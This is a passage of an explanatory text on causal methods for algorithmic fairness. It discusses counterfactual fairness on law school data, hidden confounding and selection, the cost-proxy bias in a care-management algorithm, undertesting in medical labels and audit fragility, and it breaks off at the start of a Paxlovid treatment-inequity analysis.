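The earlier cases examined differences that had already arisen, and a hidden variable could spoil the analysis. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) instead used a hidden variable to try to predict how well applicants would do at law school without penalising anyone for the effects of race or sex. They inferred each applicant's underlying knowledge from grades and test scores, and based the prediction on that alone.

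### A prediction that would survive a change of group

Let G be a person's group, X everything else on record about them, and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ_g for the prediction they would get as a member of group g. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_g = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_g′ = y | X = x, G = g)

for every record x, every prediction y and every pair of groups g and g′. Both sides describe the same people, the members of g with record x. The left side gives the predictions they actually get. The right side gives the predictions they would get if they had belonged to g′ and the change had worked its way through to their grades, their test scores and anything else that group affects. This is not the same as comparing them with members of g′ who have the same record, since those people may have needed more or less ability to achieve it.

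The simplest way to meet the definition is to predict only from variables that group does not affect. Deleting group from the inputs isn't enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving, which causes accidents and also leads people to buy red cars. One racial group likes red cars for unrelated reasons, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges its members. An insurer that also knows each driver's race can adjust for this difference in taste and use what remains as a measure of aggression. When the relationships are linear, a regression on colour alone is not counterfactually fair, but adding race makes it so.

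### Knowledge as a hidden cause

The law school data come from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They include each student's college grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and first-year average at law school (FYA), which is what a school would like to predict. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect all three, which leaves no recorded variable that a fair predictor could use. They therefore add a hidden variable K, for knowledge. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

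K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

In the first line, knowledge (K) has the same distribution whatever a person's race or sex. In the other lines, knowledge raises grades and scores, and race and sex also shift them. A program estimates the coefficients and the range of plausible values of K for each student. A regression then predicts the first-year average from K.

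Counterfactual predictions take three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. We can illustrate them with a second version of the model, which replaces K with an error term for each score. Suppose that test score = 160 − 8G + ε, where G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and ε stands for everything else about the person. A member of B scores 156. In abduction, we infer that her ε is 4. In action, we set G to 0. In prediction, we recalculate her score, which is now 164. A predictor that uses only ε gives her the same result whether G is 1 or 0. It also ranks her above a member of A who scored 156, because his ε is −4.

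Kusner and colleagues report the root mean squared error of each predictor, a measure of the typical size of its mistakes:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Uses grades, test scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Uses grades and test scores only | 0.894 |
| Uses inferred error terms (fair) | 0.918 |
| Uses inferred knowledge (fair) | 0.929 |

On these 2017 figures, fairness raised the error by 5% to 6%. The increase was perhaps small because there was little accuracy to lose. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who devised counterfactual fairness, notes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that even the ordinary predictors rank these students poorly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) used the data on Black and White students to test a method that adjusts the output of an existing predictor. The method's error was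 1.054, against 1.086 for the knowledge predictor in the same comparison.

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair. They used the knowledge model to simulate each student's grades and test scores under a different race or sex. The predictions changed with race but hardly at all with sex, because in the fitted model, sex had almost no effect on grades or test scores. The test relies on the model being correct, so it could not have revealed a mistake in the model.

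### When unequal schooling shapes ability

The model's most doubtful assumption is its first line. Suppose that talent is the same on average in two groups, and that everybody in A and half of B attend good schools. The other half of B attend poor schools, which cost them 20 points on a test. The average score is 100 in A and 90 in B. A model with a single effect of group will estimate it at 10 points and add 10 to the score of every member of B. For three people of average talent, this gives:

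| | Test score | Inferred ability, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 100 | 0 |
| Member of B, good school | 100 | +10 |
| Member of B, poor school | 80 | −10 |

All three would have scored 100 as members of A, so a counterfactually fair predictor would treat them alike. This predictor passes on half the harm the poor school did and gives a bonus to the member of B who escaped it. Average inferred ability is zero in both groups, so comparing averages does not reveal the problem. Kusner and colleagues warn that a rival definition, which equalises only average effects, would miss this kind of discrimination. Their own definition forbids it, but a predictor built on the wrong equations will still discriminate in this way.

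If the data recorded which school each person attended, the analyst could correct the scores of the right people. If the model let average knowledge differ between the groups, which might be more realistic, group would affect knowledge, and a predictor that used knowledge would no longer be fair by the definition. Other hidden causes that grades and test scores share create a similar problem. The model treats whatever the two have in common as knowledge, so private tutoring that raised both would make a student look more knowledgeable.

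Kusner and colleagues say plainly that even experiments could not in general confirm such equations, and they recommend treating the model as a conjecture.

A hospital could use the same method on medical records. It would take diagnoses, test results and visits as signs of a hidden level of health and assume that this level is the same in both groups. This would help if B's members looked healthy only because fewer doctors had examined them, but it would do harm if they really were sicker. In the example of the two groups in pain, 400 people in A and 600 in B had a severe condition. Suppose there are 1,000 treatments, enough for everyone with a severe condition, and the program ranks patients perfectly within each group. Because it assumes equal health, it gives each group 500 treatments. A hundred severely ill members of B go without, and a hundred people in A with mild cases are treated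 instead.

The disease progression model described earlier avoids this by letting disadvantaged patients be sicker at their first visit. A predictor based on that severity would not be counterfactually fair, because group membership affects severity. This is hardly a problem for a doctor, since a patient made sicker by past neglect still needs the treatment.

### How much damage a hidden cause could do

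Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, built a sensitivity analysis for predictors of this kind. In their version of the law school model, race affects grades and test scores, grades also affect test scores, and each score has an error term. They first fit the model as if the error terms were independent and train a fair predictor on them. Then they suppose that the error terms really have a correlation p, because of some hidden common cause, and refit the model accordingly. The refitted model gives the grades and test score each student would have had as a member of the other race, and they feed these into the original predictor. Their measure of unfairness is

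(1/n) × Σ (prediction from the actual record − prediction from the counterfactual record)²

where n is the number of students. With two error terms they simply try a range of values for p. With more, they set a limit on every correlation and have a computer search for the combination that does the most damage.

In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the last from numerical instability. They found a similar pattern when they used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict the staff's health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation. In both datasets, even at its worst, the fair predictor scored better than two ordinary predictors, one that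 used race as an input and one that didn't.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the score for an ordinary predictor measures something else, the average squared difference between its predictions and the fair predictor's. A more serious limitation is that the hidden cause links grades to test scores but links neither to race. If all the relationships were linear, such a cause would do essentially no harm, because both versions of the model must reproduce each group's average grades and scores and would therefore remove the same effect of race. The analysis does not test the assumption about unequal schooling.

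Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, do consider hidden causes that are related to group. They work with the direct, indirect and confounded effects from the intensive care case instead of counterfactual fairness. The strength of the hidden cause is a number Γ. If Γ is 2, any value of the hidden cause may be up to twice as common in one group as in the other, among people with the same recorded confounders. For each Γ they derive bounds on the three effects, and they train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case for each effect below a chosen limit. In simulated data with a hidden common cause of group and outcome, the bounds were:

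| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Confounded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Trained to be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from training for fairness at all. The extra gain from preparing for the worst case is uncertain, because the standard deviation of the direct effect in the middle row was 0.05 over five runs, about as large as the effect itself. Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of American drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case network predicted similar lengths for everyone. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result shows that the constraint works as designed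 but not that the predicted sentences are fair.

### The people who never applied

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) object that the usual models treat group as if it were assigned at random. Under such a model, if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have been just like the women who applied. Statisticians call this ignorability, and it normally comes from a randomised trial. It's plausible for sex at birth in a whole population, but the data contain only people who reached law school. In the 1950s, most male college students would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female, so they would have had no grades to compare.

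Fawkes and colleagues prove that ignorability survives this selection only if changing a person's sex would multiply their chance of entering the data by the same factor, whatever their grades. Some datasets clearly violate this condition. In Adult, a set of American census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, women were less than half as likely as men to be included. To meet the condition, every woman's chance of inclusion would have to more than double if she had been a man. But Adult includes everyone in the census sample who worked and earned more than $100 a year, so women who met those conditions already had a 100% chance. The law school data have no such clear-cut inclusion rule, so the argument there is that the factor would be the same for everyone only by a strange coincidence.

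Race is harder still, because it isn't random even at birth. A newborn's race is correlated with the parents' education, their income and the neighbourhood, and it is unclear which of these should also change when we imagine the newborn having a different race.

Fawkes and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. She must be exceptional to have applied, but a predictor built on a model of this kind would treat her as average. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor would rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same score.

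Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a person's score equals their talent, but disability lowers the score by 20 points. Suppose also that only people who score at least 60 apply. Non-disabled applicants then score 80 on average. Disabled applicants all have talents between 80 and 100, so they score 70 on average. Because the gap among applicants is 10 points, the model adds 10 points to disabled applicants' scores instead of 20. A disabled applicant who scores 70 ranks above a non-disabled one who scores 70, as Silva says. But the model ranks her only equal to a non-disabled applicant who scores 80, although her talent is 90.

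Fawkes and colleagues prove that even if the model is wrong, the predictor satisfies demographic parity in the data, and they argue that this may be all it does. The method would then be an indirect way to reach equal rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) went further, arguing in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two definitions are basically equivalent.

Silva refutes this with a simple predictor that converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the person's group average. When scores follow a bell curve, the converted scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But it is counterfactually fair only if everyone would have held the same rank in the other group, an assumption that cannot be tested with any data.

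Silva agrees that selection matters but considers it a problem for whoever builds the causal model, not a fault in the definition. This defends the definition, but selection can still affect any predictor a law school actually uses, because someone has to build it.

### What the rule does to admissions

Even if a college builds the right model, following it might lead to results the college regrets. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college with limited places, where people want both more graduates and a more diverse student body. They prove that policies which obey the common causal fairness rules are almost always worse on both counts than some policy that ignores those rules. The result covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific rules and rules that equalise admission rates among applicants who would graduate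 if admitted.

They prove that, under one prominent definition, the college must give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. This can happen with counterfactual fairness. Suppose admission depends on race and test score, and nobody can tell exactly what an applicant would have scored as a member of another race. Applicants with the highest chance of admission must keep that chance if their race changes, so every score they might then have had must also give the highest chance. The same reasoning applies to the people who actually have those scores, and so on until it covers everyone. A predictor based on error terms avoids this result because its equations assign each person one exact score in the other group. The college can therefore take qualifications into account only by claiming to know these exact scores, which it cannot check.

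Silva replies to objections of this kind that counterfactual fairness filters the information that goes into a prediction and was never meant to settle who gets a place, though he concedes that the original paper sometimes used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably. He says a college can combine fair predictions with targets for its intake. Once it does, however, its final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair. A defender of the rule could instead reject the premise that only graduation and diversity count. Someone who thinks an applicant has a right to the decision she would have received as a member of another race will tolerate fewer students graduating to protect that right.

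Silva thinks it is more reasonable to worry that an applicant whom a fair predictor rates highly may still face the disadvantages that lowered her scores, and may fail her course as a result. But refusing her a place for her own good assumes that she must bear the consequences of failure alone. Silva would prefer institutions to share them, for example through public funds or an easy transfer to another programme.

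### Three graphs from one census

All these methods start from a causal graph. An analyst who doesn't trust her own judgement can have an algorithm infer the graph from data, but different algorithms give different graphs. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three well-known algorithms on the same variables from the Adult data and looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

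The PC algorithm, which removes links between variables that are independent once others are held fixed, drew an arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths through marital status, type of employer and working hours. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which adds and removes arrows to improve an overall score, found a direct path from sex to salary but none from race. Fast causal inference (FCI), the only one of the three that allows for hidden common causes, reached the fewest firm conclusions and found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status. An auditor using the GES graph might report that race does not affect pay, while one using the FCI graph could not say whether race or sex does.

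One response is to show how the disagreement affects the result. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério et al. (2026) repeatedly resample the data, infer graphs consistent with expert knowledge, and report confidence intervals for fairness measures across all of those graphs. They assume that there are no hidden variables. Kilbertus and colleagues instead fix the graph and vary the strength of a hidden cause, so neither method handles uncertainty about both.

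Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card to accompany any causal claim about fairness. It records:

- the decision and the exact claim;
- the graph or graphs behind it;
- the assumptions and omissions that matter;
- whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives;
- whether the claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved;
- what the institution did in response.

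In their card for the census data, Zanna and colleagues describe the claims about paths to salary as assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and advise against any firm statement about discrimination based on one graph. This is sensible, and a card for the law school predictor would at least have shown an admissions office the assumption about equal knowledge. But they have not tested whether anyone would read or use the cards, and they offer no general rule for choosing which alternative graphs to compare, so an institution could choose ones that happen to agree.

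A card also depends on its author noticing what is missing. The example lists discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education among the omissions, but not the rule that kept people without work or earnings out of the data. Fawkes and colleagues had used that rule to show that the usual causal models cannot be right for Adult.

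## A care programme that predicted cost: when access shapes the recorded outcome

Nobody records how much patients need help, so a health system cannot learn to predict need from past patients, as a law school can learn to predict first-year grades from the grades of earlier students. To find the patients in most need, the health system has to predict a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the one of interest. American health systems have mostly chosen cost.

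In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind. Health systems and insurers use it to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from a team of nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. In the hospital system studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, a doctor considered whether the programme would help.

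The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records and 17.7% of those with scores in the top 3%, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as White patients. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. The scores did not fully reflect this, so comparing treatment rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, against 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

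### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm did what its makers had designed it to do. Among patients with the median score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

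E(Y | R = r, G = A) = E(Y | R = r, G = B)

Here R is the score and Y is the outcome. The algorithm nearly met this condition when Y was cost and clearly failed it when Y was illness.

The causal graph has arrows from illness to cost and from access to cost, because patients incur costs only for the care they get. Group has arrows to both illness and access. The algorithm was trained to predict cost, although the hospital wanted to know about illness, and nobody recorded access. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Since everyone had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road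 to Fairer Algorithms*, use the same example to argue that anyone who predicts need without data on access must work out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity affects access.

With some invented numbers, a score can predict cost perfectly and still under-serve one group. Let H be a person's number of chronic conditions and C the share of the necessary care that the person gets. Suppose that

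Y = $2,000 × H × C

where C is 1 in group A and 0.75 in group B. An algorithm predicts everybody's cost exactly, and the care programme accepts everyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with three conditions | 200 | 300 |
| Cost of a person with three conditions | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| People with four conditions | 100 | 300 |
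| Cost of a person with four conditions | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| People whom the programme accepts | 300 | 300 |
| Share accepted among people with three or more conditions | 100% | 50% |

Everyone else has two conditions or fewer. The treatment rate is 30% in both groups and every prediction is correct, so the algorithm satisfies statistical parity and is perfectly calibrated for cost. But a cost of $6,000 means three conditions in A and four in B. The programme therefore accepts 200 members of A with three conditions but turns away 300 members of B who are just as ill.

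A less accurate algorithm would have been fairer. One that used only the number of conditions would give the same score to everyone with three conditions, overestimating costs in B and underestimating them in A. The more accurate algorithm is unfair because it learns that some people cost less than their illnesses suggest. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because the real algorithm used each patient's past costs and procedures, which also depend on access.

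### Changing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many more Black patients should have qualified by simulating swaps at the cut-off. They replaced a White patient just above it with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is probably too high to serve as a target, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was predicting, and that information would not be available in advance. The simulation also brought in sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, but not sicker White ones.

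In a more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label, the outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Share who are Black |
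|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for a smaller part of total spending. This matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

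Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients predicted to have the most chronic illnesses at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. In these data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. By the time the study came out in October 2019, they had begun an unpaid collaboration to develop a better label for a future version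 of the algorithm.

The 84% covers only diagnosed illnesses, so it has the same problem as recorded health in the spending survey. In the original hospital data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so they may well have had more undiagnosed illness. A count of diagnoses is still a much better proxy than cost, because one visit can be enough to record diabetes, whereas the cost of treating it depends on access all year. But access also affects diagnosis, especially when a disease shows up only in a test.

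### Patients whom nobody tested

Developers of medical algorithms often take their labels from test results and record everyone without a result as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, study what happens when clinicians test some groups less than others. They call any difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship. Undertesting is a narrower term for lower testing rates among people with the same risk of illness. If tests are accurate, then

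P(recorded as ill) = P(ill) × P(tested | ill)

so a difference in recorded illness can come from either factor. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups are ill, and that clinicians test half of A and a quarter of B without regard to illness:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 200 | 200 |
| People who get a test | 500 | 250 |
| Positive tests | 100 | 50 |
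| Recorded rate of illness | 10% | 5% |
| Rate of illness among people with a test | 20% | 20% |

An algorithm that learns from the recorded rates, and can tell the groups apart, will predict twice as much illness in A as in B. If clinicians then use its predictions to decide whom to test, they will keep missing more of B's cases, and the next version of the algorithm will learn from those records.

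If nothing in the inputs distinguishes A from B, the algorithm will predict 7.5% for everyone, which is too low but equally so for both groups. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that undertesting one group does not make the algorithm less accurate for it than for the other, provided the two groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same characteristics carry the same risk. They measure accuracy as the chance that the algorithm ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, either within a group or between groups.

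Real groups usually differ, so Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten characteristics, a rule for who is ill, and a threshold of risk above which clinicians order a test. When one group had a higher risk and clinicians also set a higher threshold for testing it, the gap in the algorithm's accuracy between the two groups grew as clinicians missed more cases. When clinicians undertested the lower-risk group instead, accuracy within the two groups never differed by more than 0.01. In further simulations, the characteristics predicted illness differently in the two groups, as the symptoms of a heart attack can differ between women and men. The gap in accuracy grew as the groups differed more in this way and as clinicians tested one of them less often.

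The result for the lower-risk group offers only limited reassurance. In the most extreme version, clinicians missed almost every ill person in that group, yet the algorithm's ranking remained about equally accurate for both groups. Accurate ranking does little for patients who need a diagnosis but never get tested, so an audit of the algorithm alone would not detect the greater harm.

Chang and colleagues also looked for disparate censorship in hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the source of the American intensive care data described earlier. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of nine common tests, including blood counts, chest X-rays and blood cultures. Blood cultures matter especially because many algorithms learn to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction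 to infection, from definitions that count patients as not having it if they didn't get the right tests. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these raw differences don't prove undertesting. Black patients in this hospital's intensive care unit were younger on average, so clinicians may have had less reason to test some of them.

### When the true outcome stays out of reach

Predicting a different label instead of cost helped because the records already contained a better measure of illness. Chang and colleagues point out that this remedy is less useful for missing tests, since the test result already measures the right outcome but many people don't have one.

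In the invented example, reweighting solves the problem because testing had nothing to do with illness. If an analyst counts each tested member of A twice and each tested member of B four times, she gets 200 cases in each group. Suppose instead that clinicians test 250 of B's 1,000 members and find 100 cases. If they chose people without regard to illness, 400 members of B are ill. If they were good at picking likely cases, perhaps only 200 are ill and they found half of them. The records would be the same either way. Without further assumptions, the number of ill people in B could be anywhere from 100, if no untested person is ill, to 850, if every untested person is.

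*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) presents a correction based on expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for incomplete data that alternates between estimating the missing values from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. On artificial data and a sepsis task, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering overall accuracy. But no such method can use the records alone to tell the two versions of group B apart. It has to use data from tested patients and assume that untested patients with similar records are like them.

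A hospital that doubts this assumption needs new data. It could test a random sample of the patients whom clinicians would not have tested, to estimate directly how many cases they miss. Testing cannot reveal some outcomes, such as what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

### Family history that nobody wrote down

Unequal access can also distort the inputs to an algorithm. Patients whose relatives have had bowel cancer are at higher risk of the disease, but this family history is recorded only if the patient knows about it and a clinician asks. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, most of whom had joined the study at community health centres. Black participants reported a family history of bowel cancer less often than White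 participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know, although they were slightly more likely to develop the disease.

A reported family history raised the odds of bowel cancer within ten years by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants. Zink and colleagues compared two algorithms for choosing people to screen. The first left out race and underestimated the risk for Black participants. The second included race and weighted family history differently by race. Black participants made up 66% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk under the first algorithm and 74% under the second. The improvement in ranking was tiny, from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

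Missing reports alone can hardly explain the difference in what family history predicts, though Zink and colleagues believe underreporting is an important reason for it. Suppose family history raises risk by 74% in both groups, and that as many as one in five Black participants have one, though only 5.9% report it. About 15% of those who don't report a family history would then have one, which would raise the average risk in that comparison group by about 11%. A reported family history would still raise risk by about 57%, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Black participants is 29%. Wrong reports, such as mistaking a relative's stomach cancer for bowel cancer, would weaken the link much more. Zink and colleagues checked other ways of coding the answers, and family history remained more predictive for White participants.

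Whatever the reason, the algorithm that included race fitted the data better. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, also found that including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients of whether bowel cancer would return after surgery. These findings are relevant to a dispute in American medicine. Many clinical algorithms adjust for race, and critics want to remove the adjustments, some of which rest on discredited beliefs about biology.

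Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help when the label is biased. In the testing example, an algorithm without group as an input predicts 7.5% for everyone. With group added, it predicts 10% for A and 5% for B, although the true rate is 20% in both. Adding group helps when the outcomes are reliable, because the algorithm can learn that an input is less informative in one group than in the other. But it can also learn that one group gets fewer diagnoses or less care. Developers therefore need to know which parts of the data are unreliable, often more than one, before deciding whether to include race.

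### Race recorded too late

Audits also depend on knowing each patient's group, which may be recorded late. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied the records of 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. They used the date of each update to see when a patient's race became available. For almost three quarters of patients it arrived late, and for over half it was at least 60 days late. These dates show when the information reached the registry. A practice may have known it earlier, but an outside auditor would face the same delay.

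Patients whose race data arrived late were older and less healthy, made more visits and were more often White, so the delays matter more than random ones would. An audit done on time leaves out many of the sickest patients. This is another case of selection, like the example where only some people had a diagnosis on file.

To measure the effect of missing race data, Gosciak and colleagues repeated an audit of the first quarter of 2018. Immediately after the quarter ended, only 59% of the 1.8 million patients in this part of the study had a recorded race. The early audit underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had taken a standard diabetes test by 5.6 percentage points. Across all groups and six health measures, the average error was 2.2 points. Estimates of differences between groups were usually more accurate, because errors in the same direction partly cancel.

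Smaller audits were less reliable. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a difference of more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Guessing race from names and addresses, a common way to fill in missing race data, made the rates for each group more accurate on average, but it significantly improved comparisons between groups on only three of the six measures.

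Such audits are becoming part of American health policy. Gosciak and colleagues describe a California law that requires hospitals to submit yearly equity reports, a Michigan scheme that ties payments to reductions in disparities, and a federal rule that will require states to report core quality measures by race from 2027. They warn that providers could, deliberately or not, use reporting delays to get better audit results. Their own figures leave out roughly 900,000 patients whose race never became available or could not be classified.

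### How much error a fairness test can stand

Fairness audits rarely allow for errors like these. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far the usual measures of fairness could be wrong if the data had one of these faults:

- the recorded outcome is a proxy and differs from the true outcome for some people;
- part of the population is missing from the data;
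- the institution's other decisions affect the outcome, as when a bank sets the interest rates that help determine who repays a loan.

They assume the auditor sees only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. For each fault, they draw a causal graph and choose a limit on the fault's size, such as at most 5% of outcomes being wrong. A computer then searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and the limit to find bounds on the fairness measure. The sensitivity analysis repeats this search for increasingly large faults.

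Fawkes and colleagues applied this method to 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness, and trained three types of algorithm on each to satisfy several definitions of fairness. Statistical parity was the least sensitive to the faults. Rules that require an algorithm to miss the same share of true cases in each group, or to raise the same share of false alarms, were more sensitive. Rules that require predictions to be right equally often in each group were the most sensitive. One algorithm was trained on the Adult census data to have equal error rates. If 5% of the outcomes were wrong and 5% of people were missing, the true gap in its error rates could be as large as possible.

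An invented example shows how a few wrong records can hide a large difference in error rates. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, of whom 100 are ill according to the records, and an algorithm flags 80 of the 100 in each group. It appears to miss 20% of cases in both. Now suppose that another 50 members of B are ill, though their records show no illness, and that the algorithm flagged none of them. It has then missed 70 of B's 150 cases, or 47%. Wrong records for 2.5% of the 2,000 people have hidden a gap of 27 percentage points between the groups.

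Statistical parity is unaffected in this example because it doesn't use the outcome. This makes it easy to measure reliably, but it also leaves need out of the comparison, as with the two groups in pain.

The bounds describe the worst case, and Fawkes and colleagues show how much they depend on the auditor's assumptions. One of their examples uses criminal records from the United States, where every recorded reoffence is real but some go undetected. Untested patients create the same pattern, because every positive test is real but some people with the disease are never tested. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the measured share of true cases an algorithm misses is still correct if, among true cases in the same group, detection is unrelated to the algorithm's prediction, so that the recorded cases are in effect a random sample of all the cases.

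If this assumption fails, the audit can be badly misleading. Suppose that half of B's 200 ill members have textbook symptoms, that clinicians test only those 100 people, and that the algorithm flags only the same 100. The algorithm then finds every recorded case in B but misses half of the actual cases.

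## Paxlovid for COVID-19: bounds on treatment among patients who needed it

No test can show whether a patient who took a drug would have died without it. It is therefore hard to check whether doctors shared out a new drug fairly, because the patients with the strongest claim to it are those who would otherwise have died. One example is Paxlovid, a course of pills for COVID-19. American regulators authorised it in December 2021 for patients at high risk of severe illness, who have to start it within five days of their first symptoms. The federal government made it free, but Black patients still received it less often. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Outpatient Treatment of COVID-19* (Boehmer, Koumans and colleagues, 2022), a study of nearly 700,000 people who sought care for the disease, found that doctors gave Paxlovid to 20.5% of Black patients and 31.9% of White patients between April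 and July 2022.

These figures include many patients who would have recovered anyway. Doctors also act on signs that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. The gap among patients who needed the drug could therefore be larger or smaller than the overall gap. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the gap among these patients.

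### Who counts as in need

Let T be 1 for a patient who receives the drug, and let Y(0) be 1 for a patient who would die without it. Let D be 1 for the period when the drug is available and 0 for the period before. The treatment rate among those in need is

P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, D = 1)

and the inequity between two groups is the difference between their rates.

A stricter definition would count only patients whom the drug would save. Byun and colleagues mention this definition but don't use it, because guidelines for a new drug usually target high-risk patients before anyone knows who responds best, and because bounding the treatment rate under it would take much stronger assumptions. The two definitions differ for Paxlovid. Bhatia, Preiss and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of nirmatrelvir/ritonavir (Paxlovid) on hospitalization among adults with COVID-19*, estimate that it cuts the risk of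 death by 61%, so roughly two in five of the patients in need would die even with it.

### Learning the risk from before the drug existed

Nobody received Paxlovid before it existed, so the records from that time show how often patients with given characteristics died without it. The later records show who got the drug. Byun and colleagues connect the two periods with three assumptions, in which X stands for a patient's recorded characteristics:

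- outcomes in the earlier period are outcomes without the drug (consistency);
- patients with the same X have the same risk of dying without the drug in both periods (stable baseline risk);
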